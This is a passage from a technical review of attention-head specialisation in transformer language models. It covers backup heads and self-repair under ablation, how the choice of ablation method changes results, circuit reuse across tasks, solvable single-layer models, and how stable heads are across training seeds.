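Removing head A alone lowers the margin by 0.6, less than a third of what A contributes. Removing head B alone lowers it by only 0.2, so B seems hardly to matter. Removing both heads lowers it by 2.2, much more than the 0.8 total of the two separate drops.

GPT-2 small shows the same pattern. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the combined damage of removing each alone. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response was protecting it.

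To find backups, they remove the main heads, then look for heads whose ablation does more damage than before. In the invented example, B's effect grows from 0.2 to 1.6. On the name task, this method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the same backups, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

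The method worked less well elsewhere. Across 12 tests involving four kinds of head, its scores correlated only weakly with how much each head helped the model recover (average rank correlation 0.12). An experimenter also has to know which heads to remove first.

### Repair without a spare part

A small drop after an ablation doesn't prove that another head has taken over. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair on ordinary text by comparing a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the change in that logit after they removed the head. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

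Researchers have found self-repair, in which later components compensate for a removed head, in several model families. It occurred mostly for heads in later layers and was partial and erratic. Removing the same head could eliminate most of its effect on one token and little on the next, and sometimes it raised the correct token's logit.

Up to about 30 per cent of the repair may come from normalisation, a step that divides each token's vector by a measure of its size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division leaves everything else a little larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head directly supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head amplifies what remains by 2 per cent. The removal leaves 14.5, which the amplification raises to 14.79. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other head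 or neuron has changed its output.

Some neurons also cancel part of what earlier heads add. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and these neurons subtract 0.6 in response, removing the head removes the subtraction too, so the logit falls by only 0.4 even though nothing has replaced the head. Rushing and Nanda traced this effect to small sets of neurons that varied from prompt to prompt.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair generally works like this, through responses that are already active in the intact model. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and changed the signal in one or two key neurons by degrees. Of 81 later components, 68 responded along a roughly straight line:

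contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the key signal, "own" is what the component contributes without that signal, and γ is a fixed slope. A component with a negative slope contributes more as the signal weakens. A true standby component would do nothing until the signal fell below some threshold, but the line has no threshold. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the line, all with negative slopes.

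This is a good argument against the idea that backups lie dormant until needed, and it fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups' contribution grew gradually as they removed more name movers. In practice, though, a single ablation will still underestimate the contribution of the head that failed, because a head with a negative slope can help in the intact model and help more after another head fails, as the backup name movers do. Ahmad and colleagues' results also come mainly from one task, and the line no longer fits when the intervention pushes the signal well past its opposite. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's work. This may be because Ahmad and colleagues swapped signals between matched statements, which need not shrink the vector as deletion does.

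### Zero, average or borrowed output

What an experimenter puts in a head's place can change the result as well. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation uses an average, and resample ablation borrows the output from another text. Ahmad and colleagues place all three on one scale:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

In this formula, v is the value the experimenter inserts, m is the midpoint between the component's values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and Δ is the counterpart's value minus the original's. A λ of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Suppose that a component's output is 6 for true statements and 2 for false ones:

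| Inserted value | λ for a true statement | λ for a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | 2 |
| 4 (mean ablation) | 0 | 0 |
| 6 (borrowed from a true statement) | 1 | −1 |
| 2 (borrowed from a false statement) | −1 | 1 |

Zeroing the component distorts its signal instead of removing it. It pushes the signal for a true statement past the value for "false" and doubles the signal for a false statement. On a balanced test set these two effects could cancel, making an important component look irrelevant. Replacing the component's output with one from another input either changes nothing or reverses the signal, depending on which input is used.

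Mean ablation gives the cleanest result here, but only because the average comes from equal numbers of true and false statements. The choice of texts to average over can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names instead of their original sentences, which all repeated a name. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which the circuit relies on.

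Zeroing can also disturb the normalisation step more than the other methods do. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a last-layer head in a small Pythia model could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token. But the choice of method doesn't always affect the conclusion. Yin and Steinhardt repeated their comparison with zeroed outputs and with outputs borrowed from other heads, and function-vector heads still mattered most.

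### The same heads in another task

Backups and shifting roles make it hard to assign a function to one head, but a head's work may still be useful in other tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this in GPT-2 medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first found a version of the name circuit in this larger model. Then they gave the model a different task, naming the colour of one object in a list, such as the pencil when the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter.

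The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 heads that were important to either. In both, some heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil"), and mover heads copy one of several candidates to the output. The tasks differ mainly in the step between these, where the name task uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the wrong answer, while the colour task uses three other heads to steer them towards the right one. When Merullo and colleagues stopped attention from carrying the question's content to the end of the prompt, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, about what guessing among three colours would give.

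Even without this interference, the model was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads were active during the colour task but spread their attention over all the colours, so they gave the mover heads no useful signal. The researchers therefore forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7 per cent.

This figure needs careful reading because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the wrong colours. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours was bound to help, and this change alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent. Redirecting the inhibition heads is more informative because they work mainly through other heads. That change alone raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent, and with both changes in place the mover heads paid less attention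 to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore still works in a task where the model doesn't normally make good use of it.

This is much stronger evidence of reuse than anything Gu and colleagues reported for the deposit head. It also comes close to a recombination test, although the researchers had to supply the input that the model failed to produce. But other researchers found a circuit in GPT-2 small for completing a span of years, such as "from 1732 to 17", with an end year later than the start year, and Merullo and colleagues note that it shares essentially no heads with the name circuit. Choosing a name and choosing a colour both involve copying one item from a list, so the shared heads probably perform that operation rather than something common to all tasks.

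The reusable part, however, is a group of heads. Many heads in the last third of GPT-2 medium help with the copying, and their relative importance differs between the two tasks. In GPT-2 small, most of the copying continues after the loss of all three main name movers. Backups are therefore a strong objection to the idea of one head per function, but a weak one to modules in general, since a module can have several members that do similar work. Heads with several functions are a more serious problem for modules. If a function-vector head does still perform induction, sorting whole heads into groups cannot give each group a single function.

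## Solvable models of how heads divide the work

Nobody knows which division of work among the heads would be best in a real language model, so a researcher who finds a specialised head can't tell whether the task rewarded the specialisation or training just happened to end there. In some simplified models, mathematicians can calculate both the solution that training reaches and the best one available. The models in this section have a single attention layer and no positional signal.

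### One head for each task

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, analysed an attention layer that learns to do linear regression on the examples in its prompt. Each example pairs a list of input numbers with several outputs, and each output counts as a separate task. Every output is a weighted sum of its own subset of the inputs, plus noise. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the layer has to infer them from the examples to predict the outputs for a new list of inputs, called the query.

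A head compares the query with each example's inputs and averages the examples' outputs, giving closer matches more weight. For each task it has two strengths. The matching strength ω sets how much that task's inputs count in the comparison, and the output strength μ sets how much the head adds to that task's prediction. Early in training, any two heads approximately follow

rate of change of log(μ₁/μ₂) = a(ω₁ − ω₂)

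rate of change of log(ω₁/ω₂) = b(μ₁ − μ₂)

where a and b are positive constants. Suppose that both heads start with the same ω, but head 1 has a slightly larger μ. By the second equation, head 1 pulls ahead in matching strength, and by the first, that widens its lead in output strength. The loss hardly falls while the leads build up, then drops suddenly. By the end, one head dominates each task, and the starting values have decided which.

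This is a genuine winner-takes-all race, and unlike Gu and colleagues' gradient theorem, the equations follow it through training.

Dividing the work among heads also reduces the error. With H equally difficult tasks, the best possible single head has an error of 1/(1 + r) as a share of the signal, where r grows with the number of examples per input and shrinks with the noise. A trained layer with H heads has an error of about 1/(1 + Hr). With ten tasks, the single head's error is 1.8 times the layer's when r is 0.1, 5.5 times when r is 1 and 9.2 times when r is 10. As the number of examples grows, the ratio approaches the number of heads, which is the factor that Chen and colleagues give.

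The single head does worse because strong matching concentrates attention on fewer examples, so less of the noise averages out. This penalty grows exponentially with the sum of the squared matching strengths, which limits how large that sum can usefully be in any one head. A single head has to divide the limited total among ten tasks, while ten heads can each use all of it for one task.

Chen and colleagues also calculated a lower limit on the error of any layer in which all pairs of heads are equally similar. When there are as many heads as tasks, the trained layer's error is within a constant factor (about 2.7) of that limit.

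These proofs assume carefully chosen initial weights. The heads' matrices are already aligned with the tasks' inputs, and for each task one head starts ahead of the others by a fixed proportion. The key and query matrices also start out equal, so each ω is the square of a number and remains one throughout training. The same is true of each μ, so neither strength can become negative.

### Positive, negative and idle heads

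That restriction matters. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained a similar layer from ordinary random weights. Its main experiments had one task, with five inputs and 40 examples per prompt. Each head's contribution came down to one matching strength and one output strength, and some of these were negative.

| Model | Head | ω | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | Positive | 0.52 | 1.42 |
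| Two heads | Positive | 0.13 | 3.5 |
| | Negative | −0.13 | −3.5 |
| Four heads | One positive | 0.13 | 3.5 |
| | Two negative | −0.13 each | −3.5 in total |
| | One idle | about 0 | about 0 |

A positive head attends more to the examples that resemble the query and adds their outputs to the prediction, while a negative head attends more to those that resemble it least and subtracts their outputs. If s is the match between the query and an example, then for small ω, exp(ωs) is roughly 1 + ωs and exp(−ωs) is roughly 1 − ωs. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the 1s and leaves 2ωs, which is proportional to the match.

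The resulting prediction is close to what one step of gradient descent on the examples would give. The step size is 2ωμ, which is 0.887 in the two-head model. The best value is 0.879, according to He and colleagues' approximate theory. A single head has no partner to cancel the 1s, and it makes larger errors.

On this task, a model benefits from having at least one head of each sign, but more heads don't help. Models with two, three and four heads learned nearly the same predictor. The output strengths of the positive heads must add up to the right total, as must those of the negative heads, but any split within each group works equally well. How many heads share a role, and whether any are idle, depends on chance.

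This complicates measuring concentration by ablation. Removing the four-head model's only positive head would leave half of the useful signal, plus an error of 3.5 times the average output in the prompt. If the two negative heads share their role equally, removing one of them would leave three-quarters of the signal and an error half as large. In another run the positive role might be the shared one, so two networks can compute the same function and still differ in which heads look important, and by how much.

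He and colleagues also tried two tasks that drew on six inputs, two of them shared. Two heads worked together as one predictor for both tasks and gave extra weight to the shared inputs, whereas in Chen and colleagues' model each head takes its own task. With four heads, each task got its own pair. With three, the arrangement varied between runs, and one head acted as a positive head for the first task and a negative head for the second. Even then, the layer in effect ran a separate predictor for each task, although the heads couldn't be divided up by task.

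### Finding one informative token

The task in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* is single-location regression. One token in each sequence carries a signal, the rest are pure noise, and the layer has to return the informative one. In one version, the signal combines a fixed direction with one whose sign flips at random between sequences. Each head learns a single direction to detect, and the layer's output is the plain average of the heads' outputs.

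All the heads first move together towards the constant direction. They separate later, some towards one sign of the flipping direction and some towards the other. The separation is delayed because the useful difference between the heads starts at around 1/√D for token vectors of length D. This difference grows exponentially, so the delay is proportional to log √D. In a simulation with D = 10,000, the heads began to learn the constant direction after about one unit of training time and the flipping direction after about ten. Heads that started towards the wrong side could sometimes cross over later and even out the split, whereas in Chen and colleagues' model the head that leads early always keeps its lead.

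Separation helps because a head tuned to one sign will miss the other. But on any given sequence, some heads are tuned to the wrong sign, and softmax still makes their weights add up to one, so they return noise. In an example with five tokens, two heads and a signal with no constant part, one head gives the informative token a logit of 4, the other gives it −4, and both give the noise tokens 0. The heads then put 93 per cent and 0.5 per cent of their attention on the informative token, an average of 47 per cent.

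Permanently turning down one head wouldn't help, because that head is the right one for other sequences. The researchers prove that ordinary softmax can't bring the error to zero when a signal can appear in both a direction and its opposite. Their alternative, Bayes-softmax, divides by a total over all the heads, so heads with larger logits get more weight. With the same logits, the informative token gets 87 per cent of the attention. If the signal takes a limited number of values and there is a head for each, Bayes-softmax can reach the lowest possible error.

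Spare heads do more harm in some models than in others. In the regression models, an idle head learns an output strength of zero and does no harm. Language models can direct unwanted attention to the first token. The single-location model has neither option, because it averages the heads equally and has no value matrices.

The normalisation also affects what a head learns to represent. When several directions vary, softmax heads learn mixtures, such as the first direction plus or minus the second, while Bayes-softmax heads tend to learn one direction each. The same contrast appeared when a layer had to find a handwritten digit among patches of noise. Each softmax head learned a blend of several digits, while different Bayes-softmax heads learned recognisably different digits. The task was the same, so whether a simple label fits a head can depend on a detail of the architecture.

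### How much data specialisation needs

*Attention Head Specialization* studies the same task but examines how much data the heads need before they specialise, rather than how long they need to train. The researchers fix a set of N sequences and calculate the weights that minimise the training loss plus a penalty on large weights. That minimum depends on the data, the model and the penalty, but not on the optimiser. In the settings they simulated, gradient-based training from random starts reached it.

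As N grows relative to D, a layer with two heads can pass through three phases.

| Phase | Do the heads differ? | Have they found the flipping direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | No | No |
| Noise-fitting | Yes | No |
| Specialised | Yes | Yes |

In the noise-fitting phase, the two heads have different weights, but the difference reflects only random noise in the training sample. This phase appears only when the penalty on large weights is weak, and it can delay real specialisation. A researcher who compared the heads' attention patterns, or scored an ablation on the training data, could easily mistake this difference for a division of labour.

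The researchers call the start of specialisation a phase transition, though the change is continuous. The heads' alignment with the flipping direction is zero below the threshold and rises from zero above it. This puts a kink in the test-error curve, but only in the limit of infinitely long token vectors. When the signal has several features of different strengths, each has its own threshold, and the layer learns the strongest first.

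A short calculation connects the data threshold to training time. Let m be a head's alignment with the first feature, α the ratio N/D, λ the strength of the penalty, and C a number that measures how steeply the error falls as the heads begin to align with the feature. For small m and a strong penalty, the training loss changes by about

½(λ − αC)m²

With little data, the bracket is positive and the best m is zero. Once α exceeds λ/C, where C is the curvature, aligning with the feature lowers the loss. If the layer instead trains on a stream of fresh sequences without a penalty, m grows like exp(Ct), so the time to specialise, like the threshold on α, is proportional to 1/C.

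In ordinary pretraining, the amount of data a model has been trained on grows over time, so a sudden change partway through might reflect that amount rather than how the optimiser behaves. The exact match holds only when the penalty is very strong and the starting weights are very small.

The threshold depends on more than the data. Changing the penalty moves it, and the best possible estimator could detect the features with fewer sequences than the attention layer needs. The general formulas rely on replica symmetry, an assumption from statistical physics that nobody has proved for this kind of model, though the simulations agree with it in the cases the researchers tried.

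### BERT on different amounts of text

To see whether real heads behave similarly, the researchers trained BERT-Small, which has four layers of eight heads, on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, each 128 tokens long. They ran five seeds for each set size and evaluated every run at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text. Their main measure was again UAS, the share of words whose grammatical parent a head finds. This time they measured it for the single best head across all relations, using 1,000 newspaper sentences.

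UAS rose steeply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and the loss curves changed abruptly in the same range. Results also varied more between seeds near the start of the rise. Models trained on only 5,000 sequences overfitted early and never showed the sudden gain in UAS seen in models trained on 60,000.

The effects of the data and the optimiser are harder to separate here than in the solvable model. Syntactic attention emerged at all four learning rates the researchers tried, from half to four times the standard one, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a particular setting. But selecting the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss picks a point along the optimiser's path, so the learning rate can affect how many sequences the heads seem to need. The researchers propose training to convergence with an explicit penalty, which would be closer to the calculation.

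UAS also doesn't show that the heads divided the work, because it records the best head's score and would rise just as much if all 32 heads learned the same pattern. Scores for separate relations could reveal a division of labour if different heads served different relations. The four most common relations all emerged at about the same dataset size, rather than at staggered thresholds, as in the solvable model.

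A smaller experiment did reproduce the staggering. The researchers trained transformers to predict the next symbol from three groups of earlier positions, some more informative than others. Those trained on more data used more of the groups.

### What a single layer leaves out

Heads specialise in these models even without rotation, so a dominant head in a rotary network doesn't by itself show that rotation produced it. Gu and colleagues' explanation is still compatible with the models. In He and colleagues' experiments, which also used random starting weights, several heads could share one role, and chance decided how they shared it. If one first-layer head dominates in all five of Gu and colleagues' seeds, something must be favouring a single head over a shared role. It could be the rotary signal or the distance task itself.

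Some effects that complicate ablation can't occur in a single layer. The heads work in parallel and none receives another's output, so neither induction heads nor backup heads can form. These models also can't explain why the deposit head forms in the first of six layers, or why it moved when Gu and colleagues changed the input. Chen and colleagues leave positional encodings and deeper networks to future work.

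They examined whether a trained head could be used for something else. Their trained layer works well on prompts of a different length, because the best matching strength doesn't depend on the number of examples. It transfers much less well to a different kind of relationship. They proved that a single head trained on straight-line relationships shrinks the curved parts of an answer. With 100 inputs and plenty of examples, squared terms come out at about a tenth of their proper size.

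## The same GPT-style model trained many times

In the solvable models, how the heads shared a role often depended on chance. To measure the effect of chance in a language model, researchers have to train the same model repeatedly from different seeds. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 1,210 GPT-2-style models, all with absolute position encoding.

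The models had 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads each, with or without feed-forward layers, and used one of two optimisers. Each of these 24 configurations had 50 runs. Two more configurations, with 5 runs each, had 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small. The smaller models trained on 2 billion tokens and the larger ones on 9 billion.

### Matching a head to its counterpart

Because head numbers are arbitrary, Bali and colleagues look for each head's closest match in the other runs. They choose one run as the anchor and record each head's attention weights as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it might attend to. They write the grid out as one list and compare it with the list for every head in the same layer of another run. Their measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two lists divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the patterns are identical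 and 0 if they have no attention in common.

This invented example uses a text of three tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is the same for every head.

| Head | Token 2 attends to tokens 1, 2 | Token 3 attends to tokens 1, 2, 3 | Similarity to anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor head (previous token) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | – |
| Other run, head 1 (first token) | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.68 |
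| Other run, head 2 (evenly spread) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Other run, head 3 (weaker previous token) | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.98 |

The best match is head 3, with 0.98. Bali and colleagues average each similarity over 100 prompts before picking the best match, then average the best matches over all the other runs. With N runs, the stability of head h is

S(h) = (1/(N − 1)) Σₙ maxⱼ s(h, j, n)

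where s(h, j, n) is the average similarity between h and head j of run n. If the anchor head's best match scored 0.98 in this run, 0.90 in a second and 0.70 in a third, its stability would be the average of the three, 0.86.

### Stable ends and an unstable middle

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again in the last layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was widest in the 8- and 12-layer models, where the least stable layer was near the middle.

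Differences in the layer where counterpart heads formed explain little of the dip in middle-layer scores. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, the scores rose only slightly. The best match for most heads was still at the same depth, although middle-layer heads matched heads in neighbouring layers more often.

The researchers also zeroed each head of the anchor run in turn and compared the rise in perplexity with the head's stability. They conclude that in deeper layers the unstable heads matter more than other heads in the same layer, but the evidence is thin. They describe the correlations within layers as "small and somewhat noisy", and the lay summary of *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* limits the claim to "some deeper layers". In a layer of eight heads, a correlation is based on only eight points and must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at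 the usual level. Removing one head at a time also underestimates the importance of any head that has a backup.

The residual stream, the running representation of each token to which every layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads. But Bali and colleagues used a different measure for it, a score that is high when the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both models. This score ignores rotations, so two runs can match perfectly even if they store the same information along different directions. The numbers for the heads and the residual stream are therefore on different scales. The result is still plausible, because runs that predict text equally well probably pass on much of the same information, whichever heads supply it.

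### Similar patterns and similar jobs

In the example above, a head that spreads its attention evenly scored 0.83 against a previous-token head, although the two have little in common. Short texts inflate the score because early tokens have few tokens to attend to. The similarity between a perfect previous-token head and a perfectly even one is 0.68 on a text of 5 tokens and 0.30 on a text of 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 words, and they attributed this to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the fall may instead come from the inflated scores on short prompts. The dip in the middle layers needs another explanation, since every layer processed the same prompts.

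This is probably partly because heads within an early or late layer resemble one another, while those in the middle layers are more distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer had the same attention pattern in every run, the layer would score 1.0 even if the heads extracted very different information, because the score compares only attention weights and ignores the values.

The matching also isn't one-to-one, so five previous-token heads in the anchor run can all match a single head in another run. The role can then look perfectly stable even though it is spread over five heads in one model and concentrated in one head in the other. The score therefore can't show whether a role's concentration in one head recurs across runs.

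Comparing attention patterns can also miss a shared function. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that transformers can process nested brackets almost optimally with many different attention patterns. A pattern can also predict a model's behaviour without producing it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on data that fitted more than one rule. Attention patterns predicted which rule a model would follow on new kinds of input, but ablation showed that the heads with those patterns could be working against that rule.

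### Weight decay changes which heads recur

Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Bali and colleagues suspected that unchecked growth of the weights was making runs diverge, so they trained every configuration with two optimisers, Adam without weight decay and AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

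With AdamW, heads became clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward layers. The shallower models with feed-forward layers gained little. Perplexity hardly changed in most cases.

If heads recurred only because the task required them, a setting that barely affects performance should barely affect which heads recur. Here the setting had a larger effect on recurrence than on performance, so some of the recurrence must come from the training recipe. Gu and colleagues also used AdamW, so their deposit head may have recurred across five seeds partly because of that choice. Training the same rotary models without weight decay would test this.

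The comparison is clearest for the 8-layer models, where both optimisers had the same learning rate. In the models the size of GPT-2 small, AdamW had twice Adam's learning rate (0.0001 against 0.00005), so the improvement could come from either the optimiser or the learning rate.

Weight decay might make runs more alike simply by removing most of their random starting values. With the settings used for the smaller models, each step shrinks every weight by one part in 100,000. Training on 2 billion tokens, in batches of five sequences of 1,024 tokens, takes about 390,000 steps. A weight that the gradient never changed would end up at about 2 per cent of its starting value, whereas under plain Adam it would keep that value.

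A less interesting possibility is that weight decay produces more attention sinks, heads that attend to the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that stronger weight decay has this effect, up to the point where it harms training. GPT-2-style models with absolute positions develop such sinks, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces them partly to how the first feed-forward layer transforms the position vectors. Two heads that each give the first token 95 per cent of their attention have a similarity above 0.99, even if the rest of their attention goes to entirely different tokens.

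More sinks would therefore raise the stability score without making any useful role more repeatable. They would also be consistent with the unchanged perplexity, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that they could suppress sinks without making language models worse. Bali and colleagues have published their trained models, so anyone could test this explanation by deleting the first token's column from every grid and recalculating the scores.

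### The role returns, the head number doesn't

The same type of attention head can appear in every training run without forming in the same place. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia model, each trained with nine seeds. The heads appeared in every size after roughly 1,000 training steps, and the curves for different seeds of the same size were almost identical (average correlation 0.99). Their location was much less predictable, and in the smallest models they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only attention patterns, so these heads may not all have the same function.

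The number of heads in a role can vary too. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compares four runs of a two-layer model. Two runs had one previous-token head and one induction head, and the other two had two of each.

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer rotary model three times from the same random attention and feed-forward weights, changing only the token vectors, the tokeniser and the order of the data. Induction heads formed in 12 different places across the three runs, and no two runs had one in the same place.

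This complicates Gu and colleagues' explanation of the deposit head, in which one head wins because it starts out better aligned with the rotation. Here each head started with the same weights in all three runs, yet different heads won. A head's starting weights therefore don't determine on their own whether it wins, although its alignment also depends on the token vectors, which did change between runs. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a model in which three induction circuits compete. One of them tended to win when part of it started out large, but the size of the starting weights didn't reliably predict which circuit won.

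Once a circuit exists, it is much more likely to stay in the same heads during further training. Fittschen and colleagues took a model already trained on English, gave it new token vectors and a new tokeniser, and trained it again with three seeds. The sets of induction heads overlapped by 83 per cent on average across the runs, and the heads common to all three were the ones the model had started with.

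The researchers then copied the circuit, made up of two previous-token heads, four induction heads and the whole first layer, into an otherwise random model. After training on 30 million words, this model had 79 per cent of the full pretrained model's advantage over a random start. With six random heads from the same layers in place of the circuit, the figure was 37 per cent. This is direct evidence of reuse, because the heads worked in a new network with a new vocabulary. But the reusable part was a group of heads that needed a constant signal from the first layer. Without that layer, the six heads recovered only 15 per cent of the advantage.

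### One head in some runs, five in another

The most direct evidence on concentration comes from He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. They studied ten runs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on the name task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. To test a set of heads, they replaced the heads' outputs at the end of the sentence with those from a sentence with a different answer. They counted the set as sufficient if the model switched to the other answer in more than 90 per cent of cases.

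All ten models got 91 to 99 per cent of the sentences right. One head was sufficient in two of them, four needed two heads, and three needed three. In the remaining one, the smallest sufficient set the researchers found had five. The 90 per cent cut-off exaggerates some of these differences, since a set that works 89 per cent of the time doesn't count. But it can't explain all of them, because the best single head switched the answer in 99.4 per cent of cases in one run and only 23.6 per cent in another.

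Pythia models use rotary encoding, so it doesn't determine whether one head dominates on this task. Gu and colleagues' claim is about a different function, distance. The result still shows that a single run can be misleading, because a researcher who studied only one of the two single-head models could easily have reported finding a name module.

Concentration also changed within a run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent from step 20,000 onwards. Over the same period, the share of cases in which the best single head could switch the answer fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent. The smallest sufficient set of heads they found ranged from one head to five and changed size twelve times between checkpoints.

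### Runs that look equal but behave differently

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) made many of these comparisons possible by releasing 45 extra training runs, which gave five sizes of Pythia ten seeds each. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except for two unstable runs of the largest model, but individual answers were less consistent. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on about 62 per cent.

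Some of the variation between heads may reflect real differences in what the models have learned. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues extend their work on clusters of scores to English grammar, using 80 random seeds per setting. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both a rule based on sentence structure and a rule based on word order. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, most six-layer models always followed the structural rule, but some always followed the word-order rule.

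Averaging over all these runs would make the heads look unstable even if each rule always produced the same heads. Perplexity might not show that the runs had learned different rules. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with multiple-choice questions, the training losses formed a single smooth cluster even though the scores split into two. A fairer test of whether heads recur would group the runs by their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, then compare heads within each group.
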